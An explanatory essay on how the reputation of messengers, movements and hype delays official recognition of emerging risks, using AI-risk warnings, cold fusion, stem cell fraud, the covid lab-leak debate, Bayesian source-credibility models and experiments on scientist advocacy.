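# How reputational contamination delays official recognition of emerging technological risks

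## What is reputational contamination, and how can it be told from justified doubt?

Governments often hear about a new technological risk years before they act on it. One possible reason, among several, is that officials and scientists distrust the people who give the warning.

In September 2026 prominent figures, including OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei, warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, and several called for slower development. The US Defense Department replied on social media, "Americanism, not effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. It is also a large funder of work on AI risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil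 Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist, though Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. Many people outside both Anthropic and the movement share the worry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half of them gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The administration did make a policy argument, that tougher rules would let China get ahead. But the remark about effective altruism was about who else holds the worry, which has no bearing on whether the worry is correct.

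Reputational contamination is the loss of credibility that a claim suffers because of the people, movement or hype associated with it, apart from the evidence for it. It is difficult to tell from justified doubt because a source's track record is itself evidence. Someone who has raised nine false alarms deserves less trust on the tenth, and formal models can be used to estimate how much less. Contamination is any loss of credibility beyond that justified amount.

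Reputational contamination has three main sources, of which fringe advocates are the most familiar. In 2011, a physics collaboration in Italy reported neutrinos travelling faster than light, and an Italian engineer named Andrea Rossi said he had a working cold fusion reactor. Cold fusion is nuclear fusion at close to room temperature, which most physicists had dismissed after other laboratories failed to reproduce a famous 1989 result. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) describes how the philosopher of science Huw Price and a physicist friend argued over which claim was less unlikely. They agreed that the neutrino claim conflicted more with known physics, but the friend still favoured it because respectable scientists had done the work, while Rossi was a lone engineer with a chequered past. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly fastened optical lead. Rossi's reactor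 also failed to convince the physicists who later judged it for Price, so reputation had been misleading about the neutrinos but not about Rossi.

Association with an ideological movement can also contaminate a claim. The fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, once the standard-bearer of effective altruism, gives people a reason unrelated to AI to distrust the movement's warnings. The movement's politics give them another. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, note that its members lean left and that some have argued for open borders. In their reading, attacking the movement has become a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to legislation.

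Hype and failed predictions can also contaminate a field's reputation. In 2005 the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang announced that his team had taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo, but within a year the result was discredited amid findings of fraud. *Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) reports that South Korea's government then curtailed investment in stem cell research for five years and that some scientists left the field. It adds that a few of the team's lesser claims had been useful, but a Harvard group showed this only in late 2007.

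### Stigma by association and boundary-work

In 1963 the sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "courtesy stigma" for the disrepute that spreads to people who are merely connected to a stigmatised person, such as the spouse of a mental patient or the daughter of an ex-convict. Goffman thought that it weakens as it spreads outward, and that it gives people a reason to avoid or end such ties. Later writers mostly call it stigma by association. Goffman had families and friends in mind, but the idea also applies to anyone who deals with a discredited group or shares its views.

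Reputational contamination also occurs among scientists. In *Guilt by association*, Hussinger and Pellens (2019) studied the earlier collaborators of scientists found guilty of misconduct in cases that the US Office of Research Integrity investigated between 1993 and 2008. These collaborators had no part in the misconduct and had chosen to work with the guilty scientists before anyone knew of it. After the scandal, other researchers cited the collaborators 8–9% less than a control group.

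In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) used the term "boundary-work" for scientists' habit of attributing selected qualities to science in order to exclude other activities as non-science. Scientists gain authority, jobs, public money and freedom from political interference by doing this. The qualities they choose depend on whom they are arguing against. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall called science empirical and useful when arguing against the Church, but called it theoretical and praised it as high culture when arguing against engineers, whose inventions were plainly useful.

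The line can still be right, as Gieryn's second case shows. Phrenology was the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal a person's character, and anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh drove it out of science. The university refused a chair to phrenology's champion, George Combe, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely let them raise their subject. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged Combe to "produce a single practical anatomist who will consent to stake his reputation" on it. Combe answered that the experts had already shown their contempt and could not judge fairly, and he compared himself to Galileo. People with contaminated claims still argue this way, although Combe was defending a doctrine that was false.

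Price calls a field where stigma and boundary-work reinforce each other a "reputation trap". Scientists stay away because the subject is disreputable, so little respectable work appears, and critics then cite this lack as grounds for staying away. Labels help to sustain the trap. Price describes words like "crank" and "pseudoscience" as epistemic slurs, because they express disdain for a person as well as doubt about a claim. "Doomer", the dismissive label for someone who warns that AI may cause a catastrophe, works in much the same way.

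Price came to the subject through work on risk. In 2012, while planning Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and others, Price remarked that some of the dangers they wanted to study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered.

### Official recognition, and when delay begins

Official recognition is a government's acceptance that a risk deserves action. It comes in increasingly strong steps, starting with a legislative hearing or a government-commissioned report. A budget line may follow, then a standing office, and finally a binding rule or a treaty. Delay is the number of years between adequate evidence and a given step, so the same risk can have a short delay to its first report and a very long one to its first budget line.

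Cold fusion shows how much time can pass between the steps, although in that case governments were weighing a potential benefit rather than a danger. The US Department of Energy reviewed the field in 1989, the year it was announced, and again in 2004. The second panel agreed almost unanimously that funding agencies should consider well-designed proposals, but researchers complained that funding remained as hard to get as before. Some US Navy laboratories had supported the work for years, but the European Union's two large grants, together worth about €9.7 million, started only in 2020, three decades after the first American review.

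The end of such a delay is usually easy to date, but the start never is, because how much evidence is "adequate" depends on how serious a mistake would be. Price takes this point from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats a possible heart attack on slight evidence, while a court requires much more before it convicts. Price thought a 5% probability was enough to make cold fusion worth serious investigation, and read the 2004 review, in which a third of the 18 panellists found the evidence at least somewhat convincing, as support for that. Price had also bet on two developers' claims, with a threshold of 50%, and in 2019 three physicists ruled that neither had met it. The delay had therefore already begun by 2004 under the 5% threshold, but still had not begun in 2019 under the 50% one.

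The origin of covid raises the same difficulty. In May 2021, President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin again (MIT Technology Review, 2021). For the previous year, much of the press had treated the idea of a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory. The length of the delay depends on when the evidence became adequate. It was a year or more if the suspicion deserved an inquiry from the start, but there was no delay if the evidence became adequate only in January 2025, when, according to CBS News, the CIA judged a leak the likelier origin. Hindsight makes the delay even harder to judge, because people write histories of the warnings that came true, and the early evidence looks stronger there than it did at the time.

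### Other reasons why governments wait

Before blaming a delay on reputation, one has to rule out more ordinary causes. The evidence may be weak, or it may be good but point to an event so improbable that other problems rightly come first. Acting may cost more than officials think reducing the risk is worth, or it may harm people with the power to block it. The risk may also fall between departments, so that no official is responsible for reading the warning or asking for money to address it.

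Opposed interests are the hardest of these to separate from contamination, because an interested party can use contamination to discredit a warning. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have done much to promote the attacks on people who warn about AI. Nolan and Forlini add that the administration feared both losing ground to China and a fall in the stock market, which AI shares had lifted. If so, the talk of effective altruism may have been more a way to discredit the warnings than the reason for rejecting them. President Trump also immediately rejected an international slowdown even though the messengers, Altman and Amodei, were far from the fringe and run the companies that would have to slow down, so a more respectable messenger would probably not have changed his answer.

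### Four signs of contamination

Four kinds of evidence suggest that reputation did some of the work in a given case. Each can mislead.

The plainest sign of contamination is a refusal to examine the claim. In 2015 two senior Swedish physicists proposed a mechanism for Rossi's results. By their account, a plasma physics journal declined to send the paper out for review, and a preprint archive that does not review papers also refused it. Price attributed this to the reputation trap, and he may be right, but editors also have to turn some papers away unread because reviewers' time is scarce. The paper also relied on results from Rossi's reactor, and Rossi's own financial backer later declined to pay an $89 million success fee after a year-long test. A refusal is stronger evidence of contamination when the people refusing cannot name any evidence that would change their minds.

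A better test, where possible, is to keep the evidence the same and change who presents it. *Pandora's Box* describes an experiment in which University of Innsbruck researchers asked 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known former student, Sabiou Inoua. The invitations gave only Smith's name, only Inoua's name, or no name. Of those who saw Smith's name, 38.5% agreed to review, compared with 30.7% who saw no name and 28.5% who saw Inoua's. Reviewers also gave the Smith version the highest marks. Most of the gap in acceptance rates between Smith and Inoua is a bonus for fame. The penalty for obscurity is only about two percentage points, and obscurity is a much milder handicap than disrepute. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* notes that controlled experiments are few and can reach incompatible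 conclusions, and *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports the finding in its title.

Outside experiments, the evidence seldom stays fixed while the messenger changes. The laboratory-leak idea became respectable in 2021, after Donald Trump had left office and 18 scientists had signed a letter in *Science*. One of them, the biologist Alina Chan, agreed that there was no "dispositive" evidence either way, according to KFF Health News. But the virologist Stanley Perlman, who had not signed, pointed out that after 17 months nobody had found an infected animal. A long search that finds nothing is some evidence, so the change of mind was partly justified and not only a response to new messengers.

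Documented penalties for association are a third sign. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that others who had tried cold fusion research considered it "a career ender", and the citation losses that Hussinger and Pellens measured are penalties too. But penalties also fall on people who are wrong, as they did on the phrenologists, so a penalty suggests contamination only if it exceeds what the evidence justifies. Azoulay and colleagues came closer than most to measuring that excess. They followed some 60,000 earlier articles on topics related to 1,104 retracted biomedical papers, with 110,000 articles from the same journals and periods as controls. After a retraction, citations to the related articles fell by about 6%.

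Some of that is plainly justified doubt. When a journal withdrew a paper for plagiarism or a publisher's error, which does not invalidate the findings, the neighbouring articles lost nothing. But among papers whose results were entirely worthless, the neighbours suffered much more if the cause was fraud than if it was an honest mistake. Scientists in industry, who presumably have less academic standing to protect, also reacted much less than academics did. Both findings fit a fear of contamination but do not prove it, because a fraud may give readers good reason to doubt nearby work. In the 2012 version of the study, Azoulay and colleagues said they could not rule out that scientists were simply learning that a field was shaky.

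Finally, people may believe more in private than they say in public. Chan told NBC News in 2021 that the year before "it was scarier to be associated with Trump", so scientists had not wanted to call publicly for an investigation of the laboratory, as The Washington Times reported. This is self-censorship, the withholding or softening of a view to protect one's standing. But Chan said this after the idea had become respectable, when admitting it was less risky, and was speaking partly for other people. Scientists also have good reason to hold a public statement to a higher standard than a private hunch. Letters and anonymous surveys from the time are better evidence than later recollections.

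These tests can be applied to four histories, with risks that won acceptance without reputational contamination as a check. Officials and journalists laughed at astronomers who warned of asteroid impacts, and governments took up the problem only in the 1990s. Asteroids are a natural hazard, not a technology, but the record of how officials came to take them seriously is unusually full. It is unclear whether a bad reputation slowed anything in early climate science. Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, threatened the reputations of cryobiology, which studies living tissue at low temperatures, and nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules. Most researchers and officials dismissed AI risk before 2023. By December 2026 it was winning official attention, while its opponents attacked it for its associations.

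## When is it reasonable to discount a warning because of who gives it?

People cannot check most claims for themselves, so they are right to take a doctor's advice about treatment more seriously than an anonymous blogger's. This is so even though logic textbooks list the ad hominem argument, which attacks the person instead of the claim, as a fallacy. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) argue that we can use probability theory to work out how much the source should count. They build on a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which also helps to show where discounting goes wrong.

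### How a distrusted source should affect belief

The listener starts with a prior, which is how probable they think the risk is before hearing the warning. They then estimate how likely this warning would be if the risk were real, and how likely it would be if it were not real. The first estimate divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs, the listener multiplies the prior odds by that ratio to get the new odds. A ratio of 8 makes the odds eight times as high, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

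Doubt about the source changes the likelihood ratio. The listener estimates how often a reliable source and an unreliable one would each give this warning, then averages the two estimates, weighted by the probability that this source is reliable.

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a risk is real. A sound source raises the alarm with probability 0.8 if the risk is real and 0.1 if it is not. An unsound source raises it with probability 0.9 either way. If the listener is 90% sure that the source is sound, the probability of an alarm is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81 when the risk is real, and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 when it is not. The likelihood ratio of 4.5 raises the listener's belief in the risk from 5% to about 19%. If the listener is only 10% sure that the source is sound, the probabilities are 0.89 and 0.82, the ratio is barely above 1, and belief rises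 to about 5.4%.

| Trust in the source before the alarm | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the risk after the alarm | Trust in the source after the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8 | 30% | 100% |
| 90% | 4.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 8.2% | 13% |
| 10% | 1.09 | 5.4% | 1.6% |
| 0% | 1 | 5% | 0% |

If the prior probability of a danger is 5%, a warning from a source nobody trusts should leave it at 5%, not lower it. When a smoke detector goes off every time someone makes toast, its alarm is not evidence for or against a fire. Similarly, "they would have said that anyway" is a good reason to ignore a warning, but not to conclude that the danger is unreal. A 5% prior may be enough to justify an inquiry, even if the only people talking about the risk are cranks.

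A warning should lower our belief in a danger if its source is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. Hahn and colleagues give the example of a presumed liar, whose statements make the opposite more probable. This is a much stronger accusation than bias or poor judgment. A zealot who always predicts disaster is not a liar in this sense, because they also predict disaster when one is coming.

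The table's last column shows that the alarm also changes the listener's trust in the source. In the example, unsound sources raise alarms far more often than sound ones, so anyone who raises one looks less sound than before. Trust falls from 90% to 57%, but it would have fallen only to 82% if the listener had initially thought the risk as likely as not. So people who warn early about an improbable danger can lose standing even among listeners who reason well, and two reasonable listeners with different priors can hear the same warning and form quite different opinions of the person who gave it.

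Distrust also limits how much a better argument can persuade a listener who has to take it on the source's word. In the example, even if a sound source never made a mistake, an alarm from someone with a 10% chance of being sound would raise belief only to 5.6%. To raise it further, the source has to offer something the listener can check without trusting the source.

A second error is stigma by association, where listeners extend their distrust of one person to everyone who gives the same warning. Suppose that a distrusted activist raises the alarm, and that a respected laboratory with no connection to the activist then measures the danger for itself and raises the alarm too. If the laboratory is certainly sound, a listener's belief in the danger should rise from 5.4% to about 31%. A listener who discounts the laboratory as much as the activist, because both are now "the people who believe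 in that", reaches only 5.8%. The laboratory's warning deserves this extra weight only if it is independent, since ten respected people who repeat the activist's figures without checking them add very little evidence.

### When silence counts as evidence

In one common situation, a listener who hears a warning only from discredited people should think the danger is less likely than they did before hearing it. This situation arises when reliable sources would probably have noticed a real danger and said so, which makes their silence evidence against it.

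*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) gives an everyday example of how the source of a statement affects what a reader should infer from it. A reference letter that says only that James is punctual and polite can lower a reader's opinion of his suitability for university, although both remarks are favourable, because a referee who knew his work would have mentioned any ability he had. The same remarks from someone who could not judge his work should not have this effect.

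In the worked example, a reliable source stays silent with probability 0.2 if the risk is real and 0.9 if it is not. One such silence lowers a listener's belief in the risk from 5% to about 1.2%, and a distrusted activist's alarm raises it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So the listener can reasonably say "if there were anything in this, the experts would be worried", but the experts' silence justifies that doubt, not the activist's bad reputation.

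The argument from experts' silence depends on the assumption that they would have spoken if the risk were real. They may never have looked at the question, or they may keep a disreputable worry to themselves. Suppose that fear for their reputation cuts the chance of a sound source speaking to 10% if the risk is real and 2% if it is not. Silence then lowers the probability that the risk is real only from 5% to 4.6%. A listener who does not know about the fear will still treat the silence as strong evidence against the risk, which is one way a reputation trap sustains itself.

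### How people respond to sources in experiments

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people's judgments resemble the model. They gave 97 sixth-form students in South Wales short dialogues in which, for example, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. Dave had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email from excitingnews@wowee.com. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. Both the source and the number of experiments affected the ratings, and the source had the larger effect. As the model predicts, the extra experiments raised the ratings more when the report came from *Science*.

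In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates reported their belief in an energy drink before and after reading a recommendation from either a consumer watchdog or the same junk emailer. When the recommendation consisted of celebrity testimonials, the watchdog changed their minds significantly more. When it contained figures and test results, the two sources did not differ significantly, though with only 20 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Taken at face value, this second result is encouraging because detailed evidence overcame a poor source, but a little worrying because a junk emailer can make up test results.

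Activists more closely resemble the people who warn about technology. *The ironic impact of activists* (Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues, 2013) reports three pilot studies and five main studies. In the pilots, North American participants thought of typical feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric. Jarrett (2014), in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, describes two of the main studies. In one, students read about either a typical feminist who went to rallies or an atypical one who held social events to raise money, and then read an article supposedly by her about the obstacles women face. Those who had read about the typical feminist reported weaker intentions to act on the cause. The other study, of 140 Americans recruited online, found much the same for environmentalists.

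Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists* quotes a further detail from the paper, that the typical environmentalist also motivated people less than one they knew nothing about. So the typical activist reduced people's motivation, and the gap was not due only to the atypical one increasing it. But Bashir and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what they believed. Jarrett reports that participants were put off partly because they did not want to be associated with the typical activist. Someone can accept that a problem is real and still refuse to join the people campaigning about it.

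Corral (2025), in *Perceptions of environmentalists and environmental activists*, found a milder version of the same pattern. Across three studies, activism made people's views of environmentalists less favourable, though still positive overall.

### Scientists who advocate

Scientists start with more credibility than activists, and many fear losing it if they campaign. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility in an experiment on 1,235 Americans, published in 2017. According to Jacobs in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, each participant read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, either a climate scientist or a television meteorologist, and one of six Facebook posts. The posts ranged from a bare report of carbon dioxide levels to calls for a particular policy. Wilson's credibility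 fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, and not when he called for limits on emissions from power plants.

Even the nuclear post hurt Wilson's credibility "only slightly", according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. One of Kotcher's co-authors cautioned in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that none of the posts was partisan or disruptive, and that conservatives thought Wilson less credible whether or not he advocated anything.

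Some of the same researchers then varied the subject in *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), which surveyed 2,453 American adults about a scientist who discussed flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. After finding errors in their data, they published new figures in *Correction* (2019). Compared with only giving information, backing a controversial measure lowered the scientist's credibility on flu (a coefficient of −0.38), raised it on severe weather (+0.26), and made no significant difference on marijuana or climate change. People seem to react to the particular measure a scientist backs, so it is hard to draw a general rule about advocacy from these results.

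Scientists lose more credibility when their activism is more disruptive. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in which Americans compared a scientist who was an activist with one who was not. They give effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. In the first experiment, with 491 people, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants thought this scientist slightly less competent (d = 0.15) but did not agree significantly less with the message.

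In the second experiment, 636 people read about an activist scientist who had been arrested for blocking trains and a colleague who stuck to research and teaching. Their confidence in the activist's findings averaged 6.7 out of 10, against 8.2 for the colleague's (d = 0.54). Trust in other scientists working on the same topic also fell (d = 0.25), which is a fairly pure case of stigma by association, since those scientists had done nothing. The comparison may exaggerate both effects because each participant saw the two scientists one after the other, and the text described the law-abiding one as someone who openly answers questions with evidence-based information.

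In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave each of 2,856 Americans one of three versions of a news story about a protest against offshore drilling. A scientist took part in the protest, only endorsed it, or did not appear. They found very strong evidence that the scientist's role made no difference to trust in environmental scientists generally, and weak evidence that taking part damaged the scientist's own credibility no more than endorsing the protest did. But a scientist who endorses a protest has already taken a side, so the experiment cannot show how moving from neutrality to activism affects a scientist's credibility.

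Advocacy can make a scientist more credible when the subject is uncontroversial. Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, showed 996 Dutch adults an article about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the scientist in the article slightly more credible when he urged them to do it and mentioned that he had done it himself, though those who worried little about climate change tended to find him less credible.

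The largest credibility penalties come from party politics. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included political posts based on real tweets. Respondents rated strongly Republican scientists 39% less credible than neutral ones and strongly Democratic scientists 11% less credible. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. Among 135 journalists, who help decide which warnings the public hears, the penalty was 33% for Republican scientists and a statistically insignificant 5% for Democratic ones. The researchers also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a bigger penalty than the experiment found.

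Some of this discounting is probably reasonable. A scientist who campaigns may be more willing to announce alarming results whether or not they are right, which lowers the announcement's likelihood ratio. But participants in these experiments had no track record to judge by, so the results can't show that the discount was the right size. The experiments also measure trust in a messenger more than belief in a risk. Participants rated even the arrested scientist well above the middle of the scale, so those who reasoned as the model recommends would still have moved towards that scientist's conclusions.

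The reaction to the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president in 2020 is a clearer case of excessive discounting. Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* summarises a large preregistered experiment in which Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted the journal much less and asked for fewer of its articles on covid, including those on how well vaccines worked. An endorsement is some evidence about an editor's politics, but very weak evidence about the results of a vaccine trial that other people ran.

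### The possible laboratory origin of covid

The first known covid patients fell ill in Wuhan in December 2019, and many of them had links to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. The Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and studied bat coronaviruses. Before anyone investigated, infection through the wildlife trade and a laboratory leak each deserved a probability well above zero. The related SARS virus had probably reached people through the wildlife trade in 2002, and in 2004 it escaped from a laboratory in Beijing.

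In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". They cited researchers in several countries who had studied the virus's genome and concluded that it came from wildlife. This was evidence against engineering, but much weaker evidence against an accidental release, because a wild virus that escaped after researchers collected it would still look wild. The statement did not separate the two ideas, and neither did much of the press.

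The best-known people to accuse the laboratory were politicians. In April 2020 President Trump said that he had seen evidence pointing to it but could not say what the evidence was. He was blaming China for the pandemic at the time and might well have said this whether or not there had been a leak, so a listener could reasonably give the remark a likelihood ratio close to 1. The probability of a leak would then have stayed where it was, based on the presence of a coronavirus laboratory in the city where the outbreak began. People who called the idea a conspiracy theory treated a leak as far less likely than that.

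A better argument for dismissing a laboratory origin of COVID-19 was that experts seemed to agree it was implausible. In March 2020 five prominent scientists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible, and few virologists disagreed in public. An outsider could reasonably treat this as evidence against a laboratory origin, but the strength of that evidence depends on how freely the experts were speaking. Private messages made public in 2023 show that some of the five had taken a laboratory escape seriously only weeks before the article, although they say that new evidence changed their minds.

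Peter Daszak, who organised the *Lancet* statement, headed EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that had passed US research money to the Wuhan institute. The signatories had declared no competing interests, and the journal published a fuller disclosure only in June 2021. Readers then had good reason to give the statement less weight. But the rule for discredited warnings also applies to discredited denials, so readers who discount the statement should return to the view they would hold without it. Daszak's interests are not in themselves evidence of a leak or a reason to distrust other scientists who favour an animal origin.

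By May 2021, when the signatories of the letter in *Science* asked for a proper investigation of both a natural and a laboratory origin, some of the evidence had changed. A joint study by China and the World Health Organization had reported no trace of the virus in more than 80,000 animal samples from across China. This was some evidence against an animal origin, but weaker than the sample size suggests, because nobody had tested the live mammals on sale at the market when the outbreak began. News reports in May also said that three researchers at the Wuhan institute had been ill in November 2019. US intelligence agencies later concluded that the illnesses supported neither explanation over the other.

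The letter contained no new data. The signatories objected that the joint study had called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" after giving the possibility four of its 313 pages. The bigger change was in who was speaking. The signatories included Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher who had collaborated with the Wuhan institute, and Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist known for tracing the origins of HIV. Their request was hard to attribute to hostility to China. President Biden ordered the intelligence review less than two weeks later.

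The change of messengers justified holding the review but gave little reason to think a leak was much more likely. The review's public summary, released in August 2021, was suitably modest. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural exposure with low confidence, one agency towards a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three could not decide.

Most of the important scientific evidence published since then has favoured the market. In 2022 Worobey, who had signed the letter in *Science*, led a study in the same journal that mapped the homes of 155 people who had caught covid in December 2019. The homes clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known connection to it. Swabs that contained the virus were concentrated in the part of the market where traders sold live mammals. In 2024 another team reported in *Cell* that some of the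 stalls with traces of the virus also held genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch and transmit it.

This is a serious case that does not depend on the standing of anyone who signed the *Lancet* statement, but it has gaps. Doctors may have found more cases near the market because they were looking there. Investigators took the swabs after the market had closed, and a trader could have brought the virus in as easily as a raccoon dog. Jesse Bloom, a virologist who also signed the letter in *Science*, found that the samples with the most raccoon dog material contained little or no virus. No one has yet found an infected animal from before the outbreak.

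Official opinion in the United States has moved towards a laboratory origin for covid. The CIA, which had been undecided, concluded with low confidence in January 2025 that a laboratory origin was more likely, and officials told *The New York Times* that the judgment was not based on new intelligence. The agency published it two days after the Senate confirmed a new director, John Ratcliffe, who had long argued for a leak. Analysts had started the reassessment under the Biden administration, so Ratcliffe's appointment alone does not explain the result. In April 2025 the White House went further and turned the government's covid information site into a page that presented the leak as the true origin.

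In June 2025 the World Health Organization's expert group on the origins of new pathogens concluded that the weight of available evidence suggested COVID-19 had spilled over naturally from animals. It could neither investigate nor rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided information the group had asked for, including genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

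## Why do experts who share a disreputable worry keep quiet?

Experts' silence is good evidence against a risk only if worried experts would have spoken. They may keep quiet even when they are honest and the official asking them wants the truth. Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) describes how this can happen. In one example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a bad policy, but fears that saying so will look racist. The same reasoning applies to a scientist who thinks a disreputable risk is real but does not want officials to mistake them for a zealot.

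### An honest adviser with a reputation to protect

Morris models the problem as a game. A risk is either serious (1) or not (0), with equal probability at the start. An official decides how much to do about it and loses the square of the gap between that action and the truth, so the best action equals the probability that the risk is serious. The official has no information, but an adviser has seen a signal that is correct with probability γ, between one half and 1. The adviser tells the official "1" or "0" and cannot prove what the signal was.

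The official does not know whether the adviser is honest and shares the official's goal, or is an ideologue who wants as much action as possible, whatever the truth. The adviser's reputation, λ, is the probability that the adviser is honest. After the official acts, everyone learns whether the risk was serious, the official revises λ, and the two play a second round about a new risk.

The way to solve the game is to start with the last round, when nobody has a reputation left to protect. The honest adviser reports the signal and the ideologue always says 1. An official who hears 0 knows that the adviser is honest, and chooses 1 − γ, the probability that the signal was wrong. An official who hears 1 has to allow for the ideologue, and Bayes' theorem gives an action of

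(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ).

If an adviser's information is right with probability γ = 0.8, and the official thinks the adviser is unbiased with probability λ, the official's action after a report of 0 (no warning) is 0.2 whatever λ is. After a report of 1 (a warning), it is about 0.75 when λ is 0.9, 0.60 when λ is 0.5, and 0.52 when λ is 0.1. The last figure is hardly more than the 0.5 the official would have chosen without advice. So even an adviser who only wants good decisions has a reason to protect their reputation, because the official will give their next warning more weight if they are trusted.

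In the first round this can be a reason to lie. Suppose the honest adviser tells the truth and the ideologue always warns. When a risk is serious, the honest adviser warns of it with probability γ. A warning that proves true therefore lowers the adviser's reputation from λ to λγ / (λγ + 1 − λ). If the warning proves false, 1 − γ replaces γ in this formula, and the reputation falls further.

| Reputation before the warning | Official's action after it | Reputation if it proves true | Reputation if it proves false |
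| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

An adviser whose warning proves correct still loses some reputation, though less than if it had proved wrong, because an ideologue who always warns would have been right too. An adviser who reports no serious risk gains reputation even if the risk turns out to be serious. Morris also considers ideologues who sometimes report no serious risk to look honest. That changes the numbers, but a correct warning still lowers the adviser's reputation.

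An honest adviser who has seen a 1 must therefore choose between a better decision now and more influence later. With γ at 0.8, λ at 0.5 and an ideologue who cares equally about both rounds, lying is the better choice only if the later decision is more than about twelve times as important as the present one. Many experts could be in that position if they see a fringe risk as one minor subject among the many on which they hope to advise. They may also want to be promoted or rehired. Morris shows that the first-round pattern is the same whatever an adviser's reason for caring about reputation.

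If honest advisers start withholding warnings that their evidence supports, a larger share of the remaining warnings comes from ideologues. Each warning then damages the adviser's reputation more and influences the official less, so ideologues also have less reason to warn and do so less often. If honest advisers care enough about their reputations, they and the ideologues end up giving the same advice, and the official learns nothing from it about the risk or the adviser.

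Morris weighs three effects of reputation, without concluding that officials should ignore it. Ideologues give less biased advice when they have a reputation to protect (the discipline effect), and officials learn whom to trust next time (the sorting effect). The third effect is harmful, because honest advisers hold back information. Any of the three can be the largest. If honest advisers still tell the truth, the official can only gain by tracking reputations, but if communication breaks down completely, the official loses the information and gets no discipline or sorting.

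In the game, the adviser is certain to stay silent only when the present decision is relatively unimportant to them. A scientist who believed that a risk could kill millions, and cared only about good policy, would probably speak. Fear for their career or doubt about the risk explains such a scientist's silence better than a wish to save their influence for later.

In the game, everyone learns the truth straight after the decision. With an improbable catastrophe, they may not learn it for decades, or ever if precautions work. This makes things worse for the honest adviser. In the example where λ starts at 0.5, a warning lowers it to 0.33, and it recovers to 0.44 only if the danger becomes plain while the adviser is still working.

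The game also assumes that everyone knows which way the ideologue leans. If the official is equally worried about advisers who play the risk down, saying 0 no longer makes an adviser look honest, so an honest adviser has no reputational reason to lie. Morris adds that this depends on there being only two possible answers. On a finer scale, advisers would tend to give answers near the middle.

### Looking biased and looking incompetent

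Morris was following the economist Glenn Loury, who argued in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994) that the people most loyal to a community's values are mostly also those who most want to stay in good standing. If the community shuns anyone who says certain things, a person who says them anyway is more likely to be disloyal. Loyal members know this and keep quiet, which makes it even more likely that those who speak are disloyal. Something similar can happen in science. When colleagues call anyone who works on a subject a crank, as they did in research on the sun's influence on weather, careful scientists have a reason to avoid it, and a larger share of those who still work on it may then be cranks.

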